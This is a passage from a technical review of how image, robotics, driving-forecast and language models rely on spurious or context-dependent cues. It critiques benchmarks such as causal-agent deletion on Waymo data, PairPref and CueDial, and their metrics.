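Corrupted Waterbirds meets the first requirement only for the groups it scores. Noisy MountainCar comes closer to meeting it because a car that fails in either region gets a low return, but a single return doesn't show which region caused the failure. Neither test meets the third requirement.

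### Newer image tests

Contexts in real photographs are subtler than an artificial blur. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) includes a photograph of a dog that is almost impossible to identify without seeing its owners. Another shows a cheetah in snow in South Africa, and the background could lead a model to call it a snow leopard.

In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), removing an object's natural background lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points across 35 models. When the researchers removed the object instead, six representative models still identified it from the background 13.3% of the time on average. Recognition declined steadily as the background became less related in meaning to the object. Contexts that vary by degrees like this could be harder to separate than clear and blurred ones.

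The dataset in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, by Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), is the closest match to the checklist among these image tests. They used image-editing software to replace an object in a scene, such as a laptop in an office, with one that fitted the scene well, moderately or badly. They asked six vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to name the object. In some versions they added noise to the object, the rest of the scene or the whole image.

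When an object didn't suit its scene, the models became more accurate as noise hid more of the scene. But when heavy noise covered an original object, they did better if the rest of the scene was still visible. With moderate noise on the object, accuracy was about 50% for original objects but close to zero for replacements of a different kind, even ones that suited the scene. Merlo and colleagues include these replacements in their results, but Ghosal and colleagues excluded blurred birds that were much like them.

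COOCo therefore meets the first two requirements. It meets the third only partly, because noise is easy to detect but judging whether an object fits its scene takes more understanding. The editing may also leave clues, since models scored slightly higher when the software replaced an object with another of the same kind than when they saw the original. Merlo and colleagues tested finished models rather than comparing training methods, so the results can't show whether feature annotations would help.

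### Newer control tests

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, studied robot arms that use camera images and proprioception (the robot's measurement of its own position and grip). Policies with both inputs did 15.8% worse than policies with only the images. To find out when the extra input hurt performance, the team ran an image-only policy on an assembly task and replaced its actions with those of the policy using both inputs for ten steps at a time. This made little difference while the arm was moving steadily, but performance dropped noticeably when the arm had to change its motion to locate a part.

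Lu and colleagues explain that proprioception is a simpler signal than images, so the network uses it to reduce the training loss quickly and learns too little from the images. To correct this, they estimate how likely the motion is to be changing at each moment, and weaken the training updates to the proprioception part of the network when a change is likely. Policies trained this way did better than image-only ones, so proprioception was worth keeping.

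These contexts are harder to infer than a fixed noisy region because changes in motion are gradual and unlabeled in the recordings. The main score measures success on the whole task, so only the replacement experiment separates the contexts. It shows that adding proprioception did little harm during steady movement, but it doesn't show that proprioception helped there.

*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested robots on tasks that require memory, such as putting exactly two lemons into a bowl that hides them. The robot needs past images for these tasks, but they can also mislead it. In a task where the robot entered a password, the team trained a policy to track how many buttons it had pressed. The policy got better at this on new expert recordings but worse on its own attempts, and its success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. BPP instead uses a vision-language model to select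 a few important past moments, such as each button press, a selection that works much like a mask over time.

Every task in that study needs some history, so it doesn't test whether a policy can recognise when to ignore the past. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) examines models that rely on shortcuts such as their own past motion, with a driving simulator and a benchmark. A control benchmark could mix tasks that need history with tasks where relying on it is a shortcut, without telling the policy which is which, and score each kind separately.

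## Testing on recorded driving data

Ghosal and colleagues ran a third test, which they call preliminary, using the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The dataset contains recordings made by a self-driving car on public roads. Each car, cyclist or pedestrian near the self-driving car counts as one feature.

### Six guesses about one path

Each example lasts 9.1 seconds. The model receives every road user's movements for the first 1.1 seconds, along with a detailed map and the state of the traffic lights. It then predicts the self-driving car's path over the next eight seconds. The model has a lot to rely on, since 46% of the scenes contain more than 32 other road users.

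The same opening second can lead to a turn or to driving straight on, so the model offers six paths. The usual score is the minimum average displacement error (minADE), which is the average distance between the real path and the closest of the six. If $y_t$ is the car's true position at time step $t$ and $\hat y^{(i)}_t$ is its position on predicted path $i$, then

$$\mathrm{minADE}=\min_{1\le i\le 6}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert \hat y^{(i)}_t-y_t\big\rVert .$$

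In an invented example, the car drives straight ahead at a steady speed. The table gives the errors in metres for three of the six predictions, and the other three have larger errors.

| Predicted path | 2 s | 4 s | 6 s | 8 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on, slightly too slow | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Straight on, braking | 1 | 4 | 10 | 18 | 8.25 |
| Right turn | 2 | 10 | 24 | 40 | 19 |

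The minADE is 0.75 metres. If the model replaced the first path with another right turn, the minADE would rise to 8.25 metres, even though the other five predictions stayed the same. The score also doesn't depend on the probability the model assigns to each path.

### Who counts as relevant

The test requires labels that show which road users a driver can ignore. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) collected these for the dataset's validation scenes in *Causal Agents*. For each scene, five annotators watched 20 seconds and marked every road user whose presence would influence a human driver in any way. A road user counts as "causal" if any of the five marked it.

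On average, 13% of the road users in a scene are causal. Causal road users are closer to the car (28 metres away, compared with 49 for all road users), and cyclists are more likely to be causal than cars or pedestrians.

The labels determine which road users the test deletes, which explains most of these choices. If the test deleted someone the driver was reacting to, the recorded path would no longer be the right answer. Roelofs and colleagues therefore preferred to keep a few irrelevant road users, and told annotators to mark anyone they were unsure about. They asked for labels on the causal road users rather than the irrelevant ones because the causal ones are fewer and nearer, and so easier to find.

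They used people to judge importance because automated measures can fail. An algorithm can measure importance by removing one road user at a time and planning again, but this fails when two pedestrians block the road, because removing either one doesn't change the plan. A learned measure of importance could have the same weaknesses as the models under test.

Counting a road user as causal if even one annotator marked it protects well against oversights. If each annotator independently missed a relevant road user 20% of the time, all five would miss the same one about once in 3,000 cases. But this rule also produces more false alarms. If each annotator independently marked 1% of the irrelevant road users by mistake, about 5% of them would be labeled causal.

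Of the road users marked as causal, 24% were marked by only one of the five people. Roelofs and colleagues accept that the judgement is subjective, and it's impossible to tell from the marks alone whether the one person or the other four were careless.

### Four ways to empty a scene

Roelofs and colleagues deleted road users from the recordings in four ways and measured how much each model's minADE changed in each scene. The last column shows the average size of that change over six trained models.

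| Test | Road users deleted | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| RemoveNoncausal | Everyone non-causal | 0.131 m |
| RemoveNoncausalEqual | A random choice of non-causal ones, as many as there are causal ones | 0.051 m |
| RemoveStatic | Everyone who stays still, such as parked cars | 0.089 m |
| RemoveCausal | Everyone causal | 0.145 m |

Deleting all the non-causal road users changes the score almost as much as deleting all the causal ones, but the non-causal group is much larger. When equal numbers from each group are deleted, deleting the causal ones has almost three times the effect, so the models distinguish between the two groups to some extent.

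The paper's headline result is that removing non-causal road users changes minADE by 25–38%. This is easy to misread as a loss of accuracy.

| Model | minADE before | minADE after | Rise in the average | Average change per scene, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 5% | 37.5% |
| Scene Transformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 6% | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 3% | 25.7% |
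| MultiPath++, trained on all road users | 0.900 | 0.945 | 5% | 25.1% |
| Scene Transformer, trained on all, joint forecasts | 0.493 | 0.504 | 2% | 34.5% |
| Scene Transformer, trained on all, separate forecasts | 0.305 | 0.328 | 8% | 26.6% |

The headline figure, in the last column, ignores the direction of each change. If the error rises by 0.3 metres in one scene and falls by 0.2 metres in another, the average error rises by 0.05 metres, but the average size of the change is 0.25 metres. Removing the non-causal road users improved MultiPath++'s forecast in 43% of scenes. Roelofs and colleagues count these improvements because they also show that the model was using something it should have ignored. Counting them makes sense for measuring sensitivity, but the models became only 2–8% less accurate on average.

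The average also hides a few large failures. The change is less than 0.1 metres in most scenes, but more than a metre in some and as much as eight metres in a few. In one scene, the model began to predict right turns in the middle of a straight road. In another, it slowed the car down although the road had become emptier. Some of the worst cases occurred because the six paths no longer covered the same manoeuvres, as when the best path is lost in the invented example.

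### Why an irrelevant car changes the forecast

Roelofs and colleagues suggest several explanations. A model may have overfitted to features such as the number of cars in a distant car park. In support of this, they trained a MultiPath++ model well past its best point, and it became more sensitive to the deletions. A model may also use other vehicles to infer where the road is, even though it has a map. Or its training data may have included few scenes with so little traffic.

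The last explanation doesn't involve spurious features, since even a model that relied on the right road users could do badly in a scene unlike any in its training data. The deletion test can't distinguish this from reliance on irrelevant traffic.

More training data reduced the average change for MultiPath++, from 37.0% with 10% of the training set to 25.1% with all of it. Deleting road users during training also helped, even without annotation. When Roelofs and colleagues randomly deleted stationary road users with a probability of 10%, the average change fell to 22.3%, and minADE on the original scenes fell from 0.900 to 0.819. They also trained a different version of the model on about 30,000 annotated scenes, deleting road users that people had labelled non-causal. For that version, the average change fell only from 38.0% to 37.0%, and minADE fell from 0.395 to 0.373.

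### ENP's result

Ghosal and colleagues trained MultiPath++ in four ways on part of the dataset. They tested each version on annotated scenes after deleting the road users that people had judged spurious.

| Training | minADE on the emptied scenes |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.817 |
| Random deletion of any road user | 0.815 |
| Deletion of spurious road users in annotated scenes only | 0.801 |
| ENP | 0.774 |

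The third method can delete spurious road users only in the scenes that people annotated, a fifth of which went into training. ENP uses predicted labels to delete spurious road users throughout the training set. Its error is 5.3% lower than the standard model's, and more than half of that gain comes from extending the deletions to the whole training set. This supports the practical claim behind ENP, that a predictor can extend a small set of annotations to a large dataset.

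The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper reports no variation between training runs. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the scale of this variation, using five training runs of another forecasting model, MTR, on Waymo data. The standard deviation of minADE across runs was 0.003 on the full validation set and 0.026 on scenes with at most 24 road users. ENP's lead of 0.043 over standard training is well above the first figure but less than twice the second. The difference of 0.002 between standard training and random deletion is probably noise.

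The comparison also favours ENP because the method with annotated deletions, and apparently ENP too, received the annotated scenes as extra training data, while the standard model didn't. Roelofs and colleagues gave their baseline the same extra scenes to avoid this problem. Training on scenes with deleted traffic also gives a model practice on the kind of scene used in the test. Ghosal and colleagues don't report the models' errors on ordinary scenes, so ENP's effect on those is unknown.

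The comparison also leaves out an inexpensive alternative, dropping stationary road users. In Roelofs and colleagues' tests, this cut error on emptied scenes from 0.945 to 0.837, or 11%, about twice ENP's percentage gain. They used a different version of MultiPath++, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the method is worth trying before paying for annotations.

The experiment leaves out ENP's masking at test time. The test inputs already excluded the road users that people had labeled as spurious, so the feature predictor's mistakes could affect training but not these inputs.

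### What 84.9% accuracy means

Those mistakes could be common, because the feature predictor assesses one road user at a time, from the map and that road user's path. It gets no direct information about the others. If a van matters only because it is about to swerve around a cyclist, the predictor receives the same input for the van whether or not the cyclist is there.

The 84.9% figure is for the predictor trained on 20% of the annotated scenes. Only 13% of road users are causal, so a predictor that labeled every road user spurious would be right about 87% of the time on ordinary traffic. Ghosal and colleagues balanced the two classes in the predictor's training data, but they don't specify whether they also balanced the data used to compute the 84.9%. If they did, the predictor is much better than chance, but otherwise it does worse than labeling every road user spurious.

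Even on the favourable reading, the predictor makes many errors. Suppose it is right 85% of the time for both classes, in a scene with 100 road users, 13 of them causal. It would keep 11 of the causal road users and hide two. It would also keep 13 of the 87 irrelevant ones, so more than half of the road users it kept would be irrelevant. Hiding causal road users is the more serious error in a real car, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often it happens. A practitioner would need to know what share of causal road users the predictor keeps and how close the missed ones were.

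### What changes when many road users disappear

The deletion test assumes that the driver would have taken the same path without the deleted traffic. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*. Annotators judged road users one at a time, but the test deletes them together. As in the two-pedestrian problem, two people who are each unnecessary can matter as a pair. In a crowd simulator, the simulated walker often changed course when Rahimi and colleagues removed more than two neighbours who had no effect individually.

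They also object that the labels miss indirect effects. In their example, an elderly pedestrian makes a second pedestrian change direction, and the second one makes the walker behind slow down. The elderly pedestrian affects that walker without coming near them.

Roelofs and colleagues deliberately left out some of these chains. When the self-driving car was behind a queue of five cars, they expected annotators to mark only the car directly in front, because reasoning about the whole chain would be too demanding. The deletion test then removes the other four. A model given a scene with one slow car and an open road ahead of it may reasonably predict that traffic will speed up, but the test compares its forecast with a recording in which the queue was still there.

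Rahimi and colleagues write that deleting groups may make models look more robust than they are. In a case like the queue, it makes the model look less robust than it is, because the test penalizes a sensible change of forecast. Their simulation is also limited as evidence about roads, because it packs walkers into an open space where everyone's path depends on everyone else's, and it counts a neighbour as non-causal only by its measured effect. The human annotators marked anyone they were unsure about, which should have protected some borderline cases from deletion.

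### The crosswalk is still untested

The annotators' instructions are awkward to apply when a car brakes at a crosswalk for a pedestrian it hides from the driver. The instructions define a road user as non-causal if the driver would drive the same way without it. If the braking car weren't there, the driver would see the pedestrian and still stop. Under a strict reading, then, the pedestrian is causal and the car isn't.

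Many annotators would probably mark the car anyway, because the instructions also cover influence "in any way". But the example shows that a causal road user differs from a reliable feature, because the label depends on how a road user affects the driver, while reliability depends on whether the best predictor would use it. The two are most likely to differ for stand-ins such as the braking car. If annotators left the car unmarked, ENP would train the model to ignore the only clue available.

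If they did mark it, the deletion test leaves it in the scene, so the test can't show whether the model uses it. A forecaster that ignored all other traffic would pass perfectly, since deleting other road users couldn't change its output. RemoveCausal tests whether models respond to relevant traffic, but Ghosal and colleagues don't report it for ENP. RemoveCausal also removes both the pedestrian and the car, and nobody knows what the correct path would have been without them.

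The score adds to the problem because a model could get a low minADE, whether or not the car stopped, by including one stopping path among its six predictions at every crosswalk, without using information about the next lane. Even a model that was always wrong about hidden pedestrians might have only a slightly worse average score over all scenes.

A direct test would start with recorded scenes in which a neighbouring car brakes, some near a crosswalk with the view blocked and others before an ordinary turn. The tester would change only the neighbour's speed and measure the probability the model gives to stopping. That probability should change a lot near the crosswalk and very little before the turn. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) uses causal labels to focus on the traffic that matters, but it does so to evaluate simulations of that traffic.

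### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Two newer forecasting models, MTR and EDA, look better on the same kind of deletions. Jost and colleagues tested both using the human labels from 2022.

| Model | Change in minADE without non-causal road users | Without causal road users |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the 2022 study | 25–38% | 26–42% |
| MTR | 12.7% | 61.7% |
| EDA | 17.0% | 72.7% |

The newer models react less to irrelevant traffic and more to relevant traffic, as they should. They did this with only 20% of the training data, an amount at which MultiPath++ had been more sensitive in the earlier study. However, MTR and EDA date from 2022 and 2023, so they are only slightly newer than the models they beat. The two studies also trained their models differently.

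Jost and colleagues are less optimistic about their results. They gave each road user a Shapley value, which is the average change in the forecast's error when that road user is added to a random selection of the others. Many road users made forecasts worse. For the model QEANet, on a different dataset, the error was 1.116 metres with no other traffic, 1.053 with all of it and 0.961 with only the road users that improved the forecast.

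That last figure depends on knowing the true path, which Jost and colleagues used to pick the helpful road users. Selecting them this way would lower the error even if they helped partly by luck. On Waymo data, the same selection lowered MTR's error only from 0.700 to 0.695. More worryingly, QEANet models from different training runs disagreed about which road users helped almost as much as random selections would. For MTR, the road users that people had marked as causal were only slightly more likely to improve its predictions than to worsen them.

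Jost and colleagues then added a module that limits how much information about other traffic reaches the forecast. It cut MTR's sensitivity to non-causal road users from 12.7% to 11.6%, but also its sensitivity to causal ones from 61.7% to 58.1%. So the module seems to reduce the influence of all traffic somewhat, and they acknowledge that it doesn't help the model tell the two groups apart. *Curb Your Attention* (2024) tries a more selective approach, in which the model predicts causal links between road users and uses them to control its attention. This resembles ENP's mask, but without the human annotations.

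Models do worse on a harder test. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) trained models on ordinary scenes and tested them on the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant traffic, after deleting that traffic. Average minADE rose by 23–35% for four models, including 24% for MTR. This increase is a real loss of accuracy, unlike the 25–38% figure from 2022.

The deletions cause only part of the drop in performance. A simple baseline that uses only the car's own past movement also did 6% worse on these scenes, although deleting other traffic can't affect it, so the scenes themselves must be somewhat harder. Testing the same crowded scenes with nobody deleted would show how much harder they are for the full models. Navarro and colleagues also trained each model only once per benchmark, on about 30,000 scenes.

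Newer models are therefore probably less sensitive to irrelevant traffic in ordinary scenes, but they still have trouble when a lot of it disappears.

### Shortcuts in systems that drive

Unlike a forecasting model, which only predicts a path, an end-to-end driving system turns sensor data into a plan for the car to follow. It usually learns by imitating expert drivers, so it can suffer from causal confusion. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) argues that this is why such systems score well on recorded drives but poorly in closed-loop tests, where they control the car. Its proposed remedy beat earlier methods on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, with a mean success rate of 48.64%.

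*CADET* (2026) explains that tests on recordings can miss a planner's reliance on buildings or roadside objects because the standard scores depend mostly on the car's own motion. Its method looks for parts of the planner's internal representation that affect the driving decision but correspond to things that physically can't affect it. On a benchmark with known answers, it identified these parts with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.92, compared with 0.50 for the next-best method that needs no training. A physical criterion suits buildings well, but it could misjudge a stopped car in the next lane, which may be a good reason to brake even if it isn't in the way.

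*CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the idea of contexts. Its training method builds a dictionary of typical driving situations, so nobody has to define the contexts by hand, and uses it to remove misleading correlations. The paper reports that the method is more robust to biased data and noise. But *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) describes shortcut learning as an open challenge for end-to-end driving, especially in complex scenes where the system must reason about context.

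## When language and vision-language models should use a cue

A driving dataset lists its road users, so a tester can delete the irrelevant ones and see what changes, but the input to a language model has no such list. It may contain a note about the user's tastes, a retrieved document, a hint about the answer or a photograph full of objects, any of which can help with one request and mislead on the next. Five studies from 2026 measure how well current models handle such inputs. ENP's two stages, identifying the reliable features and then using only those, help locate where the models go wrong.

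### A preference that is true but does not apply

Many assistants store facts about their users and add them to later conversations. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested whether models set such facts aside when they should. Their benchmark has 1,227 pairs of situations. The stored preference and the user's request are the same in both situations of a pair, but the preference should guide the answer in only one.

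In one pair of situations, a user who likes very spicy food asks what to order at a noodle restaurant. In the first, the user is eating alone. In the second, the user is sharing the bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The preference is still true and still about food, but following it would spoil the other person's dinner.

This design meets the first two requirements of the benchmark checklist, because the same feature helps in one context and misleads in the other, and the score covers both. The main score is the rate at which a model uses the preference where it applies minus the rate where it doesn't. A model that always or never follows the preference scores zero.

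Each model received the preference in a list with 15 other memories. In the first test, it chose from four replies: one that followed the preference, two that set it aside and one that was off topic. In the second test, it wrote its own answer.

| Model | Chose the preference where it applied | Chose it where it didn't | Both choices right | Used it in both written answers | Both written answers right |
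|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4% | 11.5% | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2% | 14.7% | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 22.9% | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1% | 57.4% | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

The other four models fall between these on every measure of misuse and of success.

A preference can be relevant to a request even when the model shouldn't use it. A classifier that received only the preference and the request recommended using the preference in 99.4% of pairs. Another classifier, which also received the situation, classified the preference as relevant in both situations in 98.6% of pairs. This is reasonable, since a taste in food is relevant to ordering food. When asked whether the preference applied, the second classifier answered yes in 87.9% of the situations where it did and 25.2% of those where it didn't. A memory system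 that retrieves whatever is relevant will therefore retrieve the preference in both situations and leave the model with the harder decision of whether it applies.

### Why written answers did so much worse

Even when a model had made both choices in a pair correctly, it used the preference in both written answers 72% to 92% of the time.

The ready-made replies probably made choosing easier. When Lu and colleagues removed the stored memories, five models still chose the preference-following reply in 30–40% of the situations where it fitted and in less than 3% of those where it didn't. The difference between these rates is more than half of the score that the same models reached with the memories. The situation and the wording of the replies therefore reveal part of the answer.

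The scoring of written answers may also be too harsh. In one case, the user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit for coffee from a self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn, spending the credit on food and walking to another café. The automatic judge marked this as a failure, but somebody that particular about coffee might well prefer this plan. The judge also counts implicit reliance on a preference as use. An answer that kept the Sichuan dish and cut the chilli could therefore count as using the preference, although a very similar ready-made reply counts as setting it aside.

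Two annotators checked 200 of the pairs after the situations in 107 of them were revised. Both agreed with the intended labels in 180 pairs, including all 93 unrevised ones, and both reversed the labels in 16. Nobody manually checked the judge's verdicts on written answers.

The true rate of misuse may therefore be lower than the table suggests, but the stored preference clearly has a strong effect. For the six models tested both with and without the memories, the judge's average score for using the preference in the wrong situations was 65 to 84 out of 100 with them and 8 to 16 without.

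Telling models that a preference can be true without applying helped only partly. The instruction cut Claude Opus 5's wrong choices from 11.5% to 3.6%, but it also cut its right choices from 76.4% to 67.6%. In written answers, GPT-6 Astra used the preference on both sides 54% of the time, down from 71%, but two of the other four models tested this way got slightly worse.

### Recognising the better source

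A model may fail to use a cue properly because it hasn't noticed it, or because it noticed it and did nothing. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, separated these possibilities with 500 constructed scenarios and 13 models. In one test, two sources disagree about a fact. One source was right in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. In separate conversations, the model has to say which source has the better record and which of the two reports it accepts. The researchers then swap the records and repeat both questions. They measure the influence of the record as

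$$\Delta = P(\text{accepts source 2} \mid \text{2 has the better record}) - P(\text{accepts source 2} \mid \text{1 has the better record}).$$

| Model | Identified the better record | Influence of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |

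In the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios, all five models could identify the better record, but swapping the records never changed Qwen3.8-27B's overall choices and completely reversed GPT-6 Sol's.

Zhang and colleagues don't call either choice correct, because the evidence leaves the question open. A short calculation still favours following the record. Suppose both answers are equally likely at first, nothing else separates the reports, and the sources are right 7/8 and 1/2 of the time. When they disagree, the probability that the first is right is

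$$\frac{\tfrac78\cdot\tfrac12}{\tfrac78\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac12}=\tfrac78.$$

A model that follows one cue well may still neglect another. It also matters whether two reports come from separate observations or the same one, since two people repeating one rumour add little evidence. In the main test of this cue, the difference moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7. In a test with a different arrangement, it moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points. Qwen3.5-27B's choices shifted by 43.7 points when only the order of the text changed, even though order is not evidence about the fact.

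Naming the source with the better record shows only that a model can read the cue. ENP's first stage, the feature predictor, determines whether the cue should count in a given case, so this result doesn't show that these models pass the first stage and fail the second.

An experiment on three Qwen models supports this distinction. Repeating the relevant facts after the scenario raised the record's influence on Qwen3.5-27B from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Arranging the same facts in a structured record made no further difference. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the influence to 64.4 points, and Qwen3.6-27B reached 65.0 with the same additions. The rule added no facts about the scenario, so part of the problem had been judging what the facts were for.

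The smallest of the three models, with 9 billion parameters, stayed below one point throughout. But the rule made it more sensitive to whether reports had separate origins, so the same instruction can change the use of different cues in different models. The experiment tested only Qwen models and only prompt changes.

### Hints from guidelines and patients

Whether a model should follow a hint depends on how often such hints are right and how much the model knows without them. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions. The sentence either made a clinical claim supporting an option or just asserted that the option was correct. Each kind came in a true version and a false one that pointed to a wrong option.

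| Model | Accuracy without a hint | With a false claim | With a false assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 47.4% | 19.6% | 13.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.4% | 42.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1% | 65.3% | 44.0% |

True hints of both kinds raised every model above 88%. The bare assertions hurt performance more than the invented claims did, even though they contained no medical content. One possible reason is that a model can check a claim against the medical information it learned in training, but a bare assertion gives it nothing to check.

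Some of the changed answers are random variation, because these models don't always give the same answer twice. When asked again about 444 questions it had first answered correctly, the DeepSeek model got 20.5% wrong without a hint and 87.6% wrong with a false assertion.

The accuracies also show roughly when a model is better off with the assertions than without them. If a share $s$ of them are true, GPT-5.4's accuracy is $Ts + 0.44(1-s)$, where $T$ is its accuracy with a true one, somewhere between 88% and 100%. This exceeds 78.1% only if more than about 61–78% of the assertions are true, depending on $T$. For the DeepSeek model, the threshold is only about 39–46%. A source that is right half the time would therefore help the weaker model and harm the stronger one. The hint is a backup, like the water behind a blurred bird. (The estimate assumes that a model would treat each hint as it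 did here even if true and false ones came mixed together.)

The effect of a false assertion depended heavily on its stated source. An assertion attributed to a clinical guideline raised GPT-5.4's choice of the wrong option by 71 points, one with no stated source raised it by 53, and one attributed to the patient raised it by only 4. Assertions attributed to patients also had much less effect on the other two models. However, the benchmark assigned one source to each question, so some of the gap may come from differences between the questions. It is also unusual for a prompt to include a patient stating the correct answer to an exam question.

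In this test, the source of an assertion doesn't indicate whether it is true, because the true and false versions of each question name the same source. Outside the test, it usually makes sense to trust a guideline more than a patient about medicine, but the patient is the better source on where it hurts. Always trusting patients less would be the kind of fixed rule that contextual reliability is meant to avoid, and anyone planting false information could get around it by citing a guideline.

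### When the scene suggests the wrong answer

A photograph of a living room with a television suggests a remote control, even if none is there. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) introduces CueDial, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Some questions are misleading because the surrounding objects suggest something absent or text in the image suggests the wrong answer. The share of misleading questions, $d$, ranges from zero to a half, while the correct answers stay evenly split between yes and no. The benchmark includes answers from 40 open vision-language models, 30 of which are candidates when the task is to choose the best one.

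Let $e_C$ be a model's error rate on misleading questions, $e_N$ its error rate on questions with the same correct answer but no misleading cue, and $e_O$ its error rate on those with the opposite answer. Its expected error is then

$$\tfrac12 e_O+\tfrac12 e_N+d\,(e_C-e_N).$$

In an invented example, model A gets 2% of ordinary questions and 50% of misleading ones wrong, while model B gets 8% and 14% wrong. If no questions are misleading, A has the lower error rate, at 2% against 8%. If half are misleading, B has the lower rate, at 11% against 26%. The two rates are equal when about 14% of questions are misleading, so A is better below that share and B is better above it.

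Rankings of real models also depend on which errors are counted. Among 18 models, the ranking by errors on random objects was almost unrelated to the ranking by how often the models reported plausible objects that weren't there (rank correlation −0.15).

Mohammad and Younis predict the best model for a new set of pictures without running any candidate on it. Their score is

$$\text{error on ordinary questions} + \text{reliance}\times\hat d.$$

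One way to measure a model's reliance on the scene is to erase an object from a picture, leave the things that usually accompany it, and ask the model whether the object is there. Subtracting the model's error on an unrelated absent object in the same picture separates reliance on the scene from a general habit of answering yes.

A detector estimates $\hat d$, the share of misleading questions in the new set. Because the detector makes mistakes, its estimate needs the same correction that Stable Feature Boosting applies to its pseudo-labels. Measuring the detector's error rates takes 650 to 1,200 labelled examples from the new source of pictures.

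They registered their predictions before testing the method on new pictures from three datasets. Misleading questions made up 80% of the test. The table gives the error of the model that each rule selected.

| Pictures | Lowest ordinary error | Random choice | Score with reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages | 31.5% | 28.3% | 19.9% |
| Objects365 | 29.3% | 25.4% | 17.6% |
| COCO | 6.6% | 7.7% | 6.4% |

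On the first two datasets, choosing the model with the lowest ordinary error was worse than choosing at random. The prediction failed on COCO, where nearly every candidate answered most of the misleading questions correctly and switching models barely improved the results. On an earlier set of misleading questions from OpenImages and Objects365, the new score did no better than a much simpler rule, which was to always choose the model with the fewest false "yes" answers on the hardest part of POPE, an existing benchmark. But across 78 test sets of different kinds, the simpler rule's choice was on average 4.4 points behind the best model, compared with 2.2 for the new score's choice.

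CueDial also shows a limit of choosing models by confidence, as COSMOS does. When pasted text denied the presence of a visible object, the misled models' average confidence fell only from 0.94 to 0.86. Selection methods based on confidence were more than 40 points behind the best model, while the new score stayed within 3 points. With misleading scenes, however, methods that ran every candidate on the new pictures did better than the new score on three of the four datasets, even though the new score was given the true value of $d$.

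The first stage estimates how often a cue misleads across a whole dataset, and the second stage picks one model for that dataset. Neither stage helps that model decide whether to trust the scene in each picture. CueDial also mainly measures the harm a cue does. A model with good enough vision could answer every question from the object alone, so the benchmark never requires a model to use the scene, as a picture of a blurred bird would.

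### Whether ignoring noise costs useful context

A model trained to ignore irrelevant text could learn to ignore everything except the question. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this in *Lost in the Noise*. They took questions from 11 datasets and added a random document, a random chat history or a "hard negative", which is text that resembles the question but doesn't help answer it.

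With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0. The drop of up to 80% that the paper highlights is for a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, and it depends on using a harmonic mean, which one very low score can pull down. With an ordinary average, that model's score fell by about 45%. All seven models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The added text in these tests never helps, so a model that always ignored it would do best. In the training data, however, each question appears alone, with a distractor, with a useful hint, or with both, so a model that ignored all added text would miss the hints.

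Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three models in two ways. One rewarded only correct answers. The other also rewarded the model for copying or paraphrasing the useful text into a marked part of its reasoning. Three of the 11 datasets test whether a model can find the answer in retrieved documents, so they give some idea of what happens to useful context. These are Qwen3-4B's scores on those three datasets with irrelevant text added.

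| Dataset | Added text | Before training | Rewarded for answers | Rewarded for answers and useful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SealQA | Document | 40.3 | 33.3 | 37.6 |
| SealQA | Chat | 47.6 | 32.7 | 48.4 |
| MultihopRAG | Document | 73.8 | 68.3 | 72.4 |
| MultihopRAG | Chat | 61.0 | 58.0 | 67.7 |
| Musique | Document | 60.4 | 58.6 | 63.2 |
| Musique | Chat | 56.0 | 56.0 | 56.8 |

Rewarding only answers lowered five of the six scores, although the model's average over all 11 datasets rose. The five scores could have fallen because the model had begun to neglect its documents, or because of other side effects of training. The second reward recovered most or all of the loss. The pattern was less clear in a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. With random documents added, rewarding only answers raised its scores on SealQA and Musique but lowered its score on MultihopRAG.

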